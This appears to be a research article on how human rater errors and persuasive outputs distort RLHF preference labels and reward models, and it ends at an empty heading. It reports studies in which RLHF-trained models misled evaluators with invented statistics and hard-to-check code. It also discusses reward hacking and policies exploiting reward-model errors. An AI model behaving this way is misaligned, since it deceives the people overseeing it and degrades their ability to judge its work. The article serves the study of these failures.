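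The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other. After it, the model's arguments were more consistent, and it made up statistics that evaluators found convincing. After RLHF, the programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to locate.

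Evaluators in the reading task had too little time to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or very roughly 3,800 words. At 240 words a minute, an evaluator could read less than a fifth of that in three minutes. This is why evaluators were wrong 42.9% of the time even before RLHF, compared with 50% for guessing. After RLHF with the first reward model, they were wrong more than half the time. Ignorance alone can't make evaluators do worse than guessing, so something in the outputs must have led them towards the wrong answer.

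However, persuasive arguments for wrong answers explain only part of the 58.5% error rate. If half of the model's answers were wrong, approving 65.1% of those would produce an error rate of about 33%. To account for the rest, evaluators would have to have rejected about 52% of right answers, and so approved right answers less often than wrong ones. This estimate is rough because the 65.1% covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, but it suggests that the arguments for right answers were unusually weak or that evaluators had become suspicious of them.

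A more serious doubt concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may largely explain a significant portion of the findings. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. After fixing the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

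Even if the training had bugs, real people misjudged the outputs at the rates in the table, so the figures still show how badly evaluators can do when they are short of information and the output is convincing. The critique weakens the case for applying these results to ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards, and these models misled people much less often when they were wrong. That result fits the idea that flawed rewards teach a model to mislead, but it would also fit if the bugs affected only the runs with flawed rewards. Until someone repeats the human evaluations with corrected training, the rise from 42.9% to 58.5% is a poor guide to what a commercial model does.

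### Reasons for a wrong verdict

Other experiments, which don't depend on a model's RLHF training, test whether people believe a wrong verdict that comes with reasons. Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of raters different amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. They focused on 280 sentences on which the checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

Raters without help correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences that the checker got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. When raters saw the checker's search results and selected quotations from web pages, these figures were 79.3% and 64.0%. This help clearly improved accuracy only on the sentences the checker got right, and did no harm on the others. When raters saw the checker's reasoning and verdict as well, they correctly judged 86% of the sentences it got right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters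 on those it got wrong. The written reasoning made raters more likely to agree with the verdict, whether or not it was correct.

When raters from the same pool had become better at the task through practice, the version with reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score reduced their overall odds of giving a correct label by about 27%. A bad argument can lower a practised rater's accuracy more, since she would more often have been right without it.

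These raters knew the help could be wrong, because the page warned them in several places. The help was also separate from the text they were judging. But when a rater compares two chatbot answers, the argument is part of the answer, so she can't hide it and look only at the evidence.

### Looking for mistakes after seeing the answer

A rater who distrusts an answer can try to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how well such checking works for people outside their field. They started from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. People and model together did better than either did alone, apparently because the people questioned the model and caught its mistakes.

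When Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts, however, they found that people did best on questions of factual knowledge when they sent the model no messages. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. On questions about long stories they had no time to read, they had no knowledge of their own to use, and the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

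Deferring to the model on every question the rater can't answer can look like good oversight. Suppose a rater knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70% right, both on those 30 and on the rest. She answers her 30 correctly and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, of which 49 are right. Together they score 79%, nine points more than the model alone, although she caught no mistakes on the 70 she didn't know. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the combined score is 96.5%, and she adds only 1.5 points. She raises the score only where she knows the answer and the model gets it wrong, so her contribution shrinks as the model improves on those questions.

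The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions would lead to both more messages and more wrong answers, whatever people did with the replies.

In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 192 online participants chatted with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions with two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but participants who used it were right only 69% of the time. Another group also read arguments the model wrote for each answer. They were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model alone.

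In the second, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and were told that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to check. Those who received suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who accepted every answer without research would have done just as well.

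Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after their research. One reasoned that "more often than not, AI is correct." Many took a lack of contradicting information as a sign that the answer was right. The research still had some use, because participants' confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

A participant can reasonably become somewhat more confident in a model's answer after searching and finding nothing wrong. Suppose she starts out 75% sure the answer is right, and her research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. She should become 83% sure if she finds no contradiction and drop to 27% if she finds one. Her average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 60%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they must have given too much weight to finding nothing,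 searched in a way that favoured the answer, or found sources that supported it.

Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. The experiment can't separate this from other explanations, because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research. For example, the web pages that misled participants may have been the same kind of material that caused the model's error. A group that did the research first would show how much the answer itself influenced people. Poor advice could also explain the results of the group given suggestions, since specialists thought only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

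Participants who reported medical, legal or constructed-language experience did not do significantly better than the others. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because the statistical model estimated the effect of medical experience across all 48 questions, including those about contracts and Lojban. If a nurse did much better on surgery questions but no better on the rest, most of that advantage would be lost in the average.

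### Persuasion about opinions and donations

The largest experiments on AI persuasion measured how much people changed their minds, not whether they made errors. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people chat with an AI system or a human persuader (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). On British policy questions, AI systems shifted people's attitudes by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. In another experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI system by 21.3 pence.

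Neither result measures how often raters make errors. A person who changes her mind about a policy or gives more to charity has not made a mistake. The AI systems also had instructions to persuade, and the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas a rater usually reads a finished answer without debating it.

The AI systems' persuasiveness seemed to depend largely on how many claims they made. They wrote almost 300 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to about the length and speed of the debaters' messages, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and the number of accurate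 claims for 75%, so accuracy did not seem to add anything.

People also failed to notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If raters are similar, an answer full of specific claims may get a higher rating than a shorter, more accurate one. But nobody had asked these people to check the claims or paid them for accuracy, and both would probably make a difference. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the raters' job was to check facts, and they were right about three-quarters of the time.

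A confident tone seems to have mattered less than the earlier research on assertive answers suggests. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders but also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the systems' advantage. That result applies to policy debates, and a rater choosing between two doses may well rely more on tone because she has less other information to judge by.

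The effect on attitudes mostly faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The fading doesn't help much with labelling, because the company records the label within minutes. A retest months later may not reveal the error, because the same answer could persuade her again.

### Why training favours the errors that raters miss

In all of these experiments, people judged a fixed set of outputs. In RLHF, raters' approval also shapes which outputs the model produces next. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 30% are wrong with an obvious error, and 10% are wrong with a well-hidden error. A rater approves 90% of the right answers, 10% of those with an obvious error, and 80% of those with a hidden one. A simple stand-in for training is to keep only the answers she approves.

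| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 83% |
| Answers with an obvious error | 30% | 5% |
| Answers with a hidden error | 10% | 12% |
| Share of all errors that are hidden | 25% | 73% |
| Share of wrong answers the rater would approve | 27.5% | 61% |

Training reduces the share of wrong answers from 40% to 17%. But most of the remaining errors are hidden from the rater, so she would now approve 61% of wrong answers instead of 27.5%. This rate rises because training removed errors she could see, not because she became less careful or the model learned a new way to deceive her.

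The outcome is worse for questions that the model can't answer correctly. If all of its answers are wrong, with obvious and hidden errors in the same ratio of three to one, the same step raises her approval from 27.5% to 61% even though every answer is still wrong. Wen and colleagues reported a similar pattern, in which approval rose but correctness barely improved. Actual RLHF can go further than this example because it trains the model to produce more of the answers that raters approve, in addition to discarding those they reject.

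Which errors are hidden depends on the rater. With a specialist who approves only 20% of the answers with hidden errors, wrong answers fall from 40% to 8%, and 40% of the remaining wrong answers have hidden errors. A lawyer judging chemistry answers would miss the chemistry errors, and training would reinforce them. Fatigue that affects all answers equally is different because it doesn't favour any particular kind of answer.

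Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply this argument to AI agents that do safety research. They argue that if developers train such agents on human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, and may become harder to spot over time. They also expect agents to make different mistakes from human researchers, so reviewers' experience with colleagues' errors may not help them. Eventually, agents might make arguments that no reviewer can follow.

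The strength of the effect depends on whether raters approve right answers more often than convincing wrong ones. In the example, they approve 90% of right answers and 80% of convincing wrong ones, so further rounds would slowly favour the right answers. If they approved 95% of the convincing wrong answers, further rounds would favour those instead. Bowkis and colleagues expect trouble mainly on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, and they acknowledge that many current errors are still relatively easy to catch. They argue for the effect but do not measure it. One test they propose uses tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for anyone else, so that the specialist can supply the gold label.

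No experiment described here has measured the share of hidden errors before and after a normal round of RLHF. Wen and colleagues came closest, but there are doubts about their training, and they did not compare evaluators of different ability. It is also unknown how many wrong preference labels come from persuasive answers and how many from raters who knew too little to spot the error, however it was presented.

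Some material for such tests exists. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, and specialists marked the errors in many of them. They point out that most research on oversight checks only whether a judge reaches the right verdict, not whether she found the real problem. A rater might correctly reject an answer that gives the wrong dose, but only because she dislikes its tone. She would then approve the same dose in a better-written answer.

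## What do these errors do to a model trained on the labels?

A reward model sees the prompt and the two answers but not the rater's state. If fresh raters labelled half of the pairs and tired raters the other half, the model can't tell the halves apart. At best, it can learn how often raters prefer each answer, averaged over their states. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk express this average as

p̄(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Σₛ P(s) · σ(r(x, y₁ | s) − r(x, y₂ | s))

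Here r(x, y | s) is the score that a rater in state s implicitly gives an answer, P(s) is how common that state is, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. If the schedule links states to items, P(s) becomes P(s | x), as in the error map.

Suppose fresh raters prefer the answer with the right dose 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 3, and tired raters choose at random. If half of the raters are tired, raters choose that answer about 73% of the time overall, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1. It would learn the same gap if every rater were fresh but only mildly preferred the answer with the right dose.

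### Errors that favour neither answer

Suppose a rater's state flips her label with probability q, whichever answer is better. If p is the share of fresh raters who prefer y₁, then

p̄ = (1 − q)p + q(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2q)(p − ½)

With q = 0.2, a true preference of 0.80 becomes 0.68, and the difference in scores falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The better answer still scores higher, as it does for any q below one half.

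But large gaps shrink by a larger factor than small ones. Suppose 99% of fresh raters prefer the right dose to a wrong one, and 55% prefer a slightly friendlier tone. With q = 0.2, the gap for dose falls from 4.6 to 1.35, and the gap for tone from 0.20 to 0.12. The dose then counts 11 times as much as the tone, down from 23 times. Random errors can therefore change how a model trades one quality against another, even when they leave every pair in the right order.

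They also make each label less informative, so finding out which of two nearly equal answers raters prefer takes about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many when q is 0.2.

A reward model usually can't identify the flipped labels, so it can't ignore them. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculated the lowest possible error rate for detecting flips with one label per pair. If an analyst knows the true gap d and initially considers a flipped label as likely as a correct one, her chance of misjudging the label is 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3.

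### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wu randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. He then trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion, and measured the reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, on unaltered test pairs. The margin halved when 16.3% of the training comparisons were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

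A model that exactly matched the flipped probabilities would lose half its margin when 25% of the labels were flipped if all pairs were nearly tied, and at a lower flip rate if some preferences were clear. The DeBERTa result fits this, but the Gemma result is too high for the labels alone to explain. Wu's models saw each pair only once, so incomplete training may have affected the margin. The curve he fitted through the five flip rates may also have affected it. A halved margin is less serious than it sounds, because if all gaps shrank equally, a developer could compensate by letting the language model move further from its starting point.

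Accuracy changed much less than the margin, as the table shows.

| Labels swapped at random | Accuracy lost | Test pairs on which the model's choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The model trained on the original labels was right on only about 67% of test pairs, and guessing would give 50%, so a loss of 4.5 points is about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Wu nevertheless describes accuracy as virtually unchanged until a large share of the labels is wrong. That description fits when 10% of the labels are flipped, because the loss is then small enough to miss in a routine check.

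The last column may overstate the damage, because two models trained on the same labels also differ somewhat. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) found that training runs of a text classifier disagreed on 9.5% of test items when only the random seed changed. Some of the 11% in the first row could be this kind of variation.

Other evidence suggests that label noise can damage a model without lowering its accuracy. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), one model's test accuracy rose slightly as label noise increased, but its implied rewards matched the true rewards less closely and its answers tended to win fewer comparisons.

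Wu also found that random flips made reward models rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flips. The flips did not favour long answers, so the extra reliance must come from how the model learns. The model may still be able to learn length from noisy labels when it can't learn subtler qualities, because length is easy to detect and most comparisons contain some information about it. *PaTaRM* (2025) suggests the opposite, that 10% to 20% noise can discourage a model from relying on superficial patterns, but its experiments used a different type of reward model, so both could be right.

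### Flips on close pairs

Raters probably make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. Wu therefore compared swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins against swapping them on the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly eliminated the reward signal and changed DeBERTa's choice on 40% of test pairs, while swapping the clear pairs left the signal largely intact and changed the choice on 23%.

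This result is surprising because one would expect flipped labels on clear pairs to do the most harm. In Bradley-Terry training, a label changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gives to the opposite label. For a correct label, that probability is about 0.05 on a pair with a score gap of 3, compared with 0.5 on a tie. Wu's explanation, that close pairs contribute most of what a reward model learns, therefore makes sense for correct labels. But if the label on the clear pair is flipped, the probability is 0.95. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

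The test is also more extreme than rater fatigue would be, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. A tired rater who guesses on close pairs gets only about half of them wrong, so her labels on those pairs contain little information but aren't consistently wrong.

### Choosing and training with a damaged reward model

To test whether flipped labels lead to worse answers, Wu used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. He generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model pick one per prompt, and scored the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. When that model also made the picks, they scored 0.335 points higher than random answers on its own scale. This improvement shrank as the flip rate rose and was about zero at 50%.

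The result at 50% was inevitable, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The comparison also favours the reward model trained on the original labels, since a model trained on the same labels judged its choices. The test therefore measures how far each damaged model departs from the undamaged one, not how good people would find the answers.

Wu adds that the scores from every damaged model rose as N grew, which gave an illusion of progress. This would happen with any reward model, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. The result still shows that developers shouldn't treat a rising reward as evidence of better answers.

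Both reward models were small. Wu notes that commercial ones typically have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more, and that larger models may tolerate more flips or may make the damage harder to detect. He also flipped labels in a dataset, HH-RLHF, that already contained errors. He puts those at 10% to 15% of labels, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. Because these estimates differ so much, the total error rate after a 10% flip is unknown.

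Random flips also do harm when developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on the labels, even though in theory such flips preserve the ranking. In Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), *Learning Where It Matters*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a win rate of 32.1% on a standard benchmark, which fell to 25.1% when 20% of the labels were flipped at random. Repeated runs on the original labels varied by only about 1.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that plain direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method of this type, is highly sensitive to random flips at rates up to 30%. Luo and colleagues also found that DPO's quality fell steadily as the flip rate rose.

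### Errors that lean one way

Tired raters may also tend to choose one kind of answer, such as the shorter one. The reward model's input includes the answers' text but no information about the raters' fatigue, so the model can learn to reward brevity.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how such a lean could pass through training. Let f be the share of labels from raters in the altered state, and δ the change in their probability of choosing a certain answer. The average preference then changes from p₀ to

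p̄ = p₀ + fδ

Suppose 20% of the labels come from tired raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely than fresh ones to choose the shorter answer. If fresh raters have no preference, the shorter answer is chosen 53% of the time overall instead of 50%. This raises the shorter answer's score relative to the longer one's by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

Errors that favour one side can reverse a ranking, unlike errors that favour neither. If fresh raters choose the shorter answer 49% of the time, a three-point shift raises its share to 52%, and the reward model learns to prefer it.

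Developers then train the language model, or policy, on these scores. The penalty for departing from the original model is λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' distributions of answers differ. A large λ keeps the model close to where it started, while a small λ lets it pursue small differences in reward. In theory, the best policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

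where π_ref is the original model. An extra 0.12 in reward therefore multiplies the odds of the shorter answer against the longer one by exp(0.12/λ). The table assumes that the original model was equally likely to give either answer.

| λ | The odds of the shorter answer rise by a factor of | Its share of the two answers becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

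With λ = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' 53% preference for the shorter answer. With smaller values of λ, it exaggerates this slight preference until it gives the shorter answer most of the time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that their values for f and δ are illustrative, not measured. They worry that distressed raters might come to prefer answers that immediately validate a user's feelings. The formula also describes an ideal optimum, and real training may stop well before it. A reward model trained on many kinds of pairs may not learn the full 0.12.

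A consistent bias can also be hard to correct for during training. Cho and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF after flipping labels either at random or to favor shorter answers. When length-dependent flips affected 20% of the labels or more, Dr. DPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, became less accurate than plain DPO. The accuracy of their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking would change if the model changed slightly, declined smoothly. This result comes from one small model, and real raters are unlikely to follow such a strict rule.

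*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flipped label depend on features of the pair, including length, and found that accuracy fell sharply as flips became more common.

Systematic errors can do less damage than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested both kinds on labels that recorded how much better one answer was than the other. Reward model accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 64.7% and 67.3% when the labels were shifted systematically, but fell to 62.9% when half of them were made random. A shift may do little harm if it mostly changes how strongly raters seem to prefer an answer, or if it is unrelated to anything in the model's input, like a habit of clicking on the left answer when the answers are placed left or right at random.

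### Errors that raters share

Raters who work under the same conditions may make the same errors at the same time. Suppose an office is short-staffed for a month and everyone there starts to favour short answers. Over several years, the raters might favour long answers in other months, but a dataset collected in that month contains only the bias towards short ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with the design effect, which measures how much information a sample loses when its members resemble each other:

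design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two raters in the same group. With groups of 200 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 20.9. If 1,000 raters each give one label, their labels provide as much information as labels from about 48 independent raters.

In this model, correlation makes an accidental lean more likely without changing the average shift fδ. If raters have no preference overall, the share of 1,000 independent raters who choose the shorter answer has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If correlation makes those 1,000 raters only as informative as 48 independent ones, the standard deviation is about 7 points. Shared conditions could easily produce a lean larger than the three points in the previous example, and the reward model would learn that lean in the same way.

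Hiring more people at the same offices adds little information. With ρ = 0.1, an office of any size provides at most as much information as 10 independent raters, so five offices can never provide more than 50 raters' worth. If the company spread its 1,000 raters over 20 offices of 50, they would provide as much information as about 169 independent raters. But the benefit depends on ρ, and 0.1 is also an illustrative value. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

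### Can a stronger model copy the errors?

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model (the student) learns from the labels of a weaker supervisor. Researchers use it to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hope the student will learn the task without learning the supervisor's mistakes.

Errors that depend only on the rater's state should be the easiest for a student model to avoid learning. The student predicts a label from the input, and no feature of the input predicts whether the rater was tired, so the student can't learn these errors as a rule to apply to new items. Slice discovery can't find them either, because it searches for patterns in the inputs and these errors leave none.

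Theories of weak-to-strong training support this reasoning. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a student improves on its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split a supervisor's error e into a part the student can represent, e∥, and a part it can't, e⊥. For a simple linear student,

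supervisor's squared error = ‖e∥‖² + ‖e⊥‖²

student's squared error = A + ‖e∥‖²

where A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. In their example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Only the direction of the supervisors' errors differs. The supervisor's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to what the student will learn.

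A model trained on the labels predicts from the item alone. With enough labels, it therefore learns the average effect of slips that depend only on the rater's state, not the individual slips.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports the most direct experiments. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The weak supervisors could use only some of the features, while the students trained on their labels could use more. The students could therefore imitate their supervisors' errors perfectly, and they were barely more accurate than their supervisors. The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels themselves.

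A third test combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of one weak supervisor. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips but did not exceed it. By analogy, if a rater knows no pharmacology and also makes random slips when tired, a student might learn to avoid her slips but still copy her mistakes about doses.

The researchers also found large differences on ordinary language tasks. They flipped the same number of labels in each version of a dataset, choosing them at random in one version and flipping those on the longest prompts in another. Students quickly learned the errors on long prompts, but often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random.

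Khan and Misri saw a similar difference when they trained a classifier to choose an option, such as which department should handle a customer's message. With the original labels, its accuracy was 86.9%. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing 20% with the wrong option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points, nearly as much as 40% random errors (8.7 points). They ran each condition once, and a language model had written all the labels, so the figures don't apply directly to human raters. The experiment also can't separate the effect of choosing a plausible wrong option from the effect of choosing the same one every time.

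Models trained on flawed labels seem to copy some kinds of error more than others. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), a student model learned from another model's labels to find and classify names in text. When the student missed a name, the labelling model had also made an error there 79% of the time. When the student gave a name the wrong type, the labelling model had also made an error there 55% of the time. This doesn't prove that the student copied the errors, because some names may be hard for any model to find.

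In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, adding random noise to a weak model's labels made them harder for student models to imitate but did not make the students more accurate, so the result gives companies no reason to prefer tired raters. According to the paper, random noise is also very unlike the human errors that matter for supervising highly capable systems. Raters with persistent gaps in their knowledge are closer to the supervisors whose errors the students copied than tired raters are.

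A student can also copy unpredictable errors if the input reveals the label. In one experiment, every prompt included a sentence stating the weak supervisor's verdict. Students recovered only 0.2% of the gap in accuracy between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% normally. A company could create a milder version by including the rater's name and the time of day in the model's input, because the student could then learn to predict when labels will be careless.

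Training a model without human labels may sometimes work better than training it with them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an assistant trained without human labels that scored about as well on average as one trained on production-grade human labels. The first assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Errors in the human labels might explain part of this, but the comparison doesn't show which errors or how many.

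### Memorised errors

Even if a model can't learn a rule for the errors, it may memorise individual wrong labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* claims that reward models do this with noisy preferences and that the errors then grow during policy training. A model that memorises one wrong label about a medicine might also misjudge answers to similar questions, though this would affect fewer answers than learning a rule such as "short answers are better".

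Models that learn the average of conflicting labels should become less confident, and some results look more like this than memorisation. As Wu increased the proportion of flipped labels from 0% to 50%, the share of test pairs on which the reward model was both confident and right fell from 39% to almost zero, but the model did not become confidently wrong more often. In all of Khan and Misri's noisy runs, the classifier's average confidence fell below its accuracy.

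But these results come from new items, where memorised labels have the least influence. Wu's models also saw each training pair only once, so they had little chance to memorise it. Repeated training increases the risk of memorisation. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, students often improved at first and then began to learn the weak model's errors, so it can matter when training stops.

### Gold labels from tired raters

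A company needs reliable labels to decide when to stop training and which version of a model to use. Suppose tired raters wrongly choose the shorter answer on 10% of pairs. One model learns to make the same errors, and another gets every pair right. If equally tired raters make those errors in the gold labels used to test both models, the first scores 100% and the second 90%, so the company will choose the worse model.

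When label errors favour neither answer, the better student still scores higher, but by less. Suppose two students are right on 95% and 90% of pairs, and 14% of the gold labels are wrong at random. Their measured accuracies are 82.4% and 78.8%, so the measured difference is 3.6 points instead of 5. A company would need a larger test set to be sure which student is better.

This problem also arose in the language experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The researchers usually decided when to stop training by checking the student against more of the weak supervisor's labels. They got better results when they used correct labels instead, but a company can do this only if it can get better labels than the ones it trains on.

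### Policies that look for high scores

A reward model whose errors are small on average can still mislead a policy, because training favors answers with high scores, and some scores are high by mistake. Suppose answers vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors have the same standard deviation and are unrelated to quality. The best-scoring of 64 answers will score about 3.3 above average, but its quality will be only about 1.7 above average, because half of the apparent gain is error.

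Random flips in the labels can increase a reward model's errors, because each label carries less information. After training, the reward model makes the same mistake each time it scores the same answer, so a policy can find and exploit these mistakes. Random rater errors can therefore affect what a policy does, even though no model could learn them as a rule. Rater errors that follow a pattern, such as favoring persuasive wrong answers, are even easier for the policy to exploit.

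*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes a test with full reinforcement learning, which Wu's experiments lacked. The researchers trained one policy using a reward model trained on clean preferences and another using a reward model trained on noisy ones. A separate model scored both policies in place of a human judge. The scores kept rising with the clean reward model, but with the noisy one they began to fall late in training, while the policy moved further from its starting point. The win rates were 74.3% with the clean reward model and 48.7% with the noisy one. The late fall is consistent with a policy that first finds better answers and then increasingly finds answers that the reward model scores too highly.

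## How can these errors be found and corrected?

To find errors caused by its raters' states, a company needs to record who labelled each pair and under what conditions, as well as the prompts, answers and choices. It also needs to include some pairs that serve only as checks.

### Signals beyond the items

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rater identity | Gaps in one person's knowledge, or a habit of clicking on one side | Changes within the same person |
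| Time stamp | Long shifts, missed breaks, drift over weeks | Whether a pause was rest or a search for a fact |
| Position in the session | Labels that change as the session goes on | Whether fatigue, practice or earlier items caused the change |
| Response time | Answers given faster than anyone could read | Slow but inattentive work |
| Hidden repeats | Labels that the rater doesn't reproduce | Errors she makes both times |
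| Hidden gold items | Wrong labels | Errors on pairs with no agreed answer |

Labelling software can log the first four with almost no extra work. Repeats and gold items take up working time. If one pair in ten is a check, a rater who labels 200 pairs a day produces only 180 new labels.

Public preference datasets contain few of the signals needed to find these errors. HH-RLHF doesn't record who rated each item or when, though PRISM does link scores to individual people. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, logs of who received which tasks are often missing too. If a dataset has time stamps but no rater IDs, an analyst can see that labels changed over several weeks, but can't tell whether the same raters began labeling differently or different people took over.

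Other labelling projects also leave out this information. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) lists 21 earlier datasets that researchers use to test methods of combining labels. None has time stamps, although three record how long each label took.

### Testing whether raters get worse

To test whether raters make more errors late in a session, the company can hide gold items among the ordinary pairs and shuffle all the pairs separately for each rater. It then compares error rates on the gold items in the first and second halves of the session.

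At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of gold answers needed in each half is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. To detect a rise from 10% to 14%, the company needs about 1,030 gold answers in each half. A rater who labels 200 pairs a day, one in ten of them gold, gives about 10 gold answers in each half. The test would therefore take about 103 working days, such as 52 raters for two days. The company could manage with 200 different gold items if it showed each one to about ten raters, half of them early in the session and half late.

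Detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 30% would take only about 60 gold answers in each half, while detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800. If raters differ greatly in how much they tire, the company also needs more raters, because extra answers from the same few people add little information about everyone else.

Averaging across raters is a poor way to find rare lapses. If only one rater in a hundred goes from 10% to 30% errors, detecting the change in the average would take about 356,000 gold answers in each half. Checking that rater alone takes about 60 per half, or six days of work. But a company that checks 100 steady raters separately will wrongly flag about five of them, so it should retest flagged raters on new days.

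To show that fatigue caused a difference between the halves, the company would also have to vary the breaks, as described earlier.

Gold items also don't work for matters of taste. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose checking whether raters agree with themselves rather than with an expert. Suppose careful people split 60 to 40 over two poems. A careful rater will agree with a careful expert 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% for someone who guesses. But if her preference is firm, she will agree with herself every time, while the guesser will do so only half the time. A company could therefore repeat items and compare how often labels change when the repeat comes early or late.

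### An audit for strain

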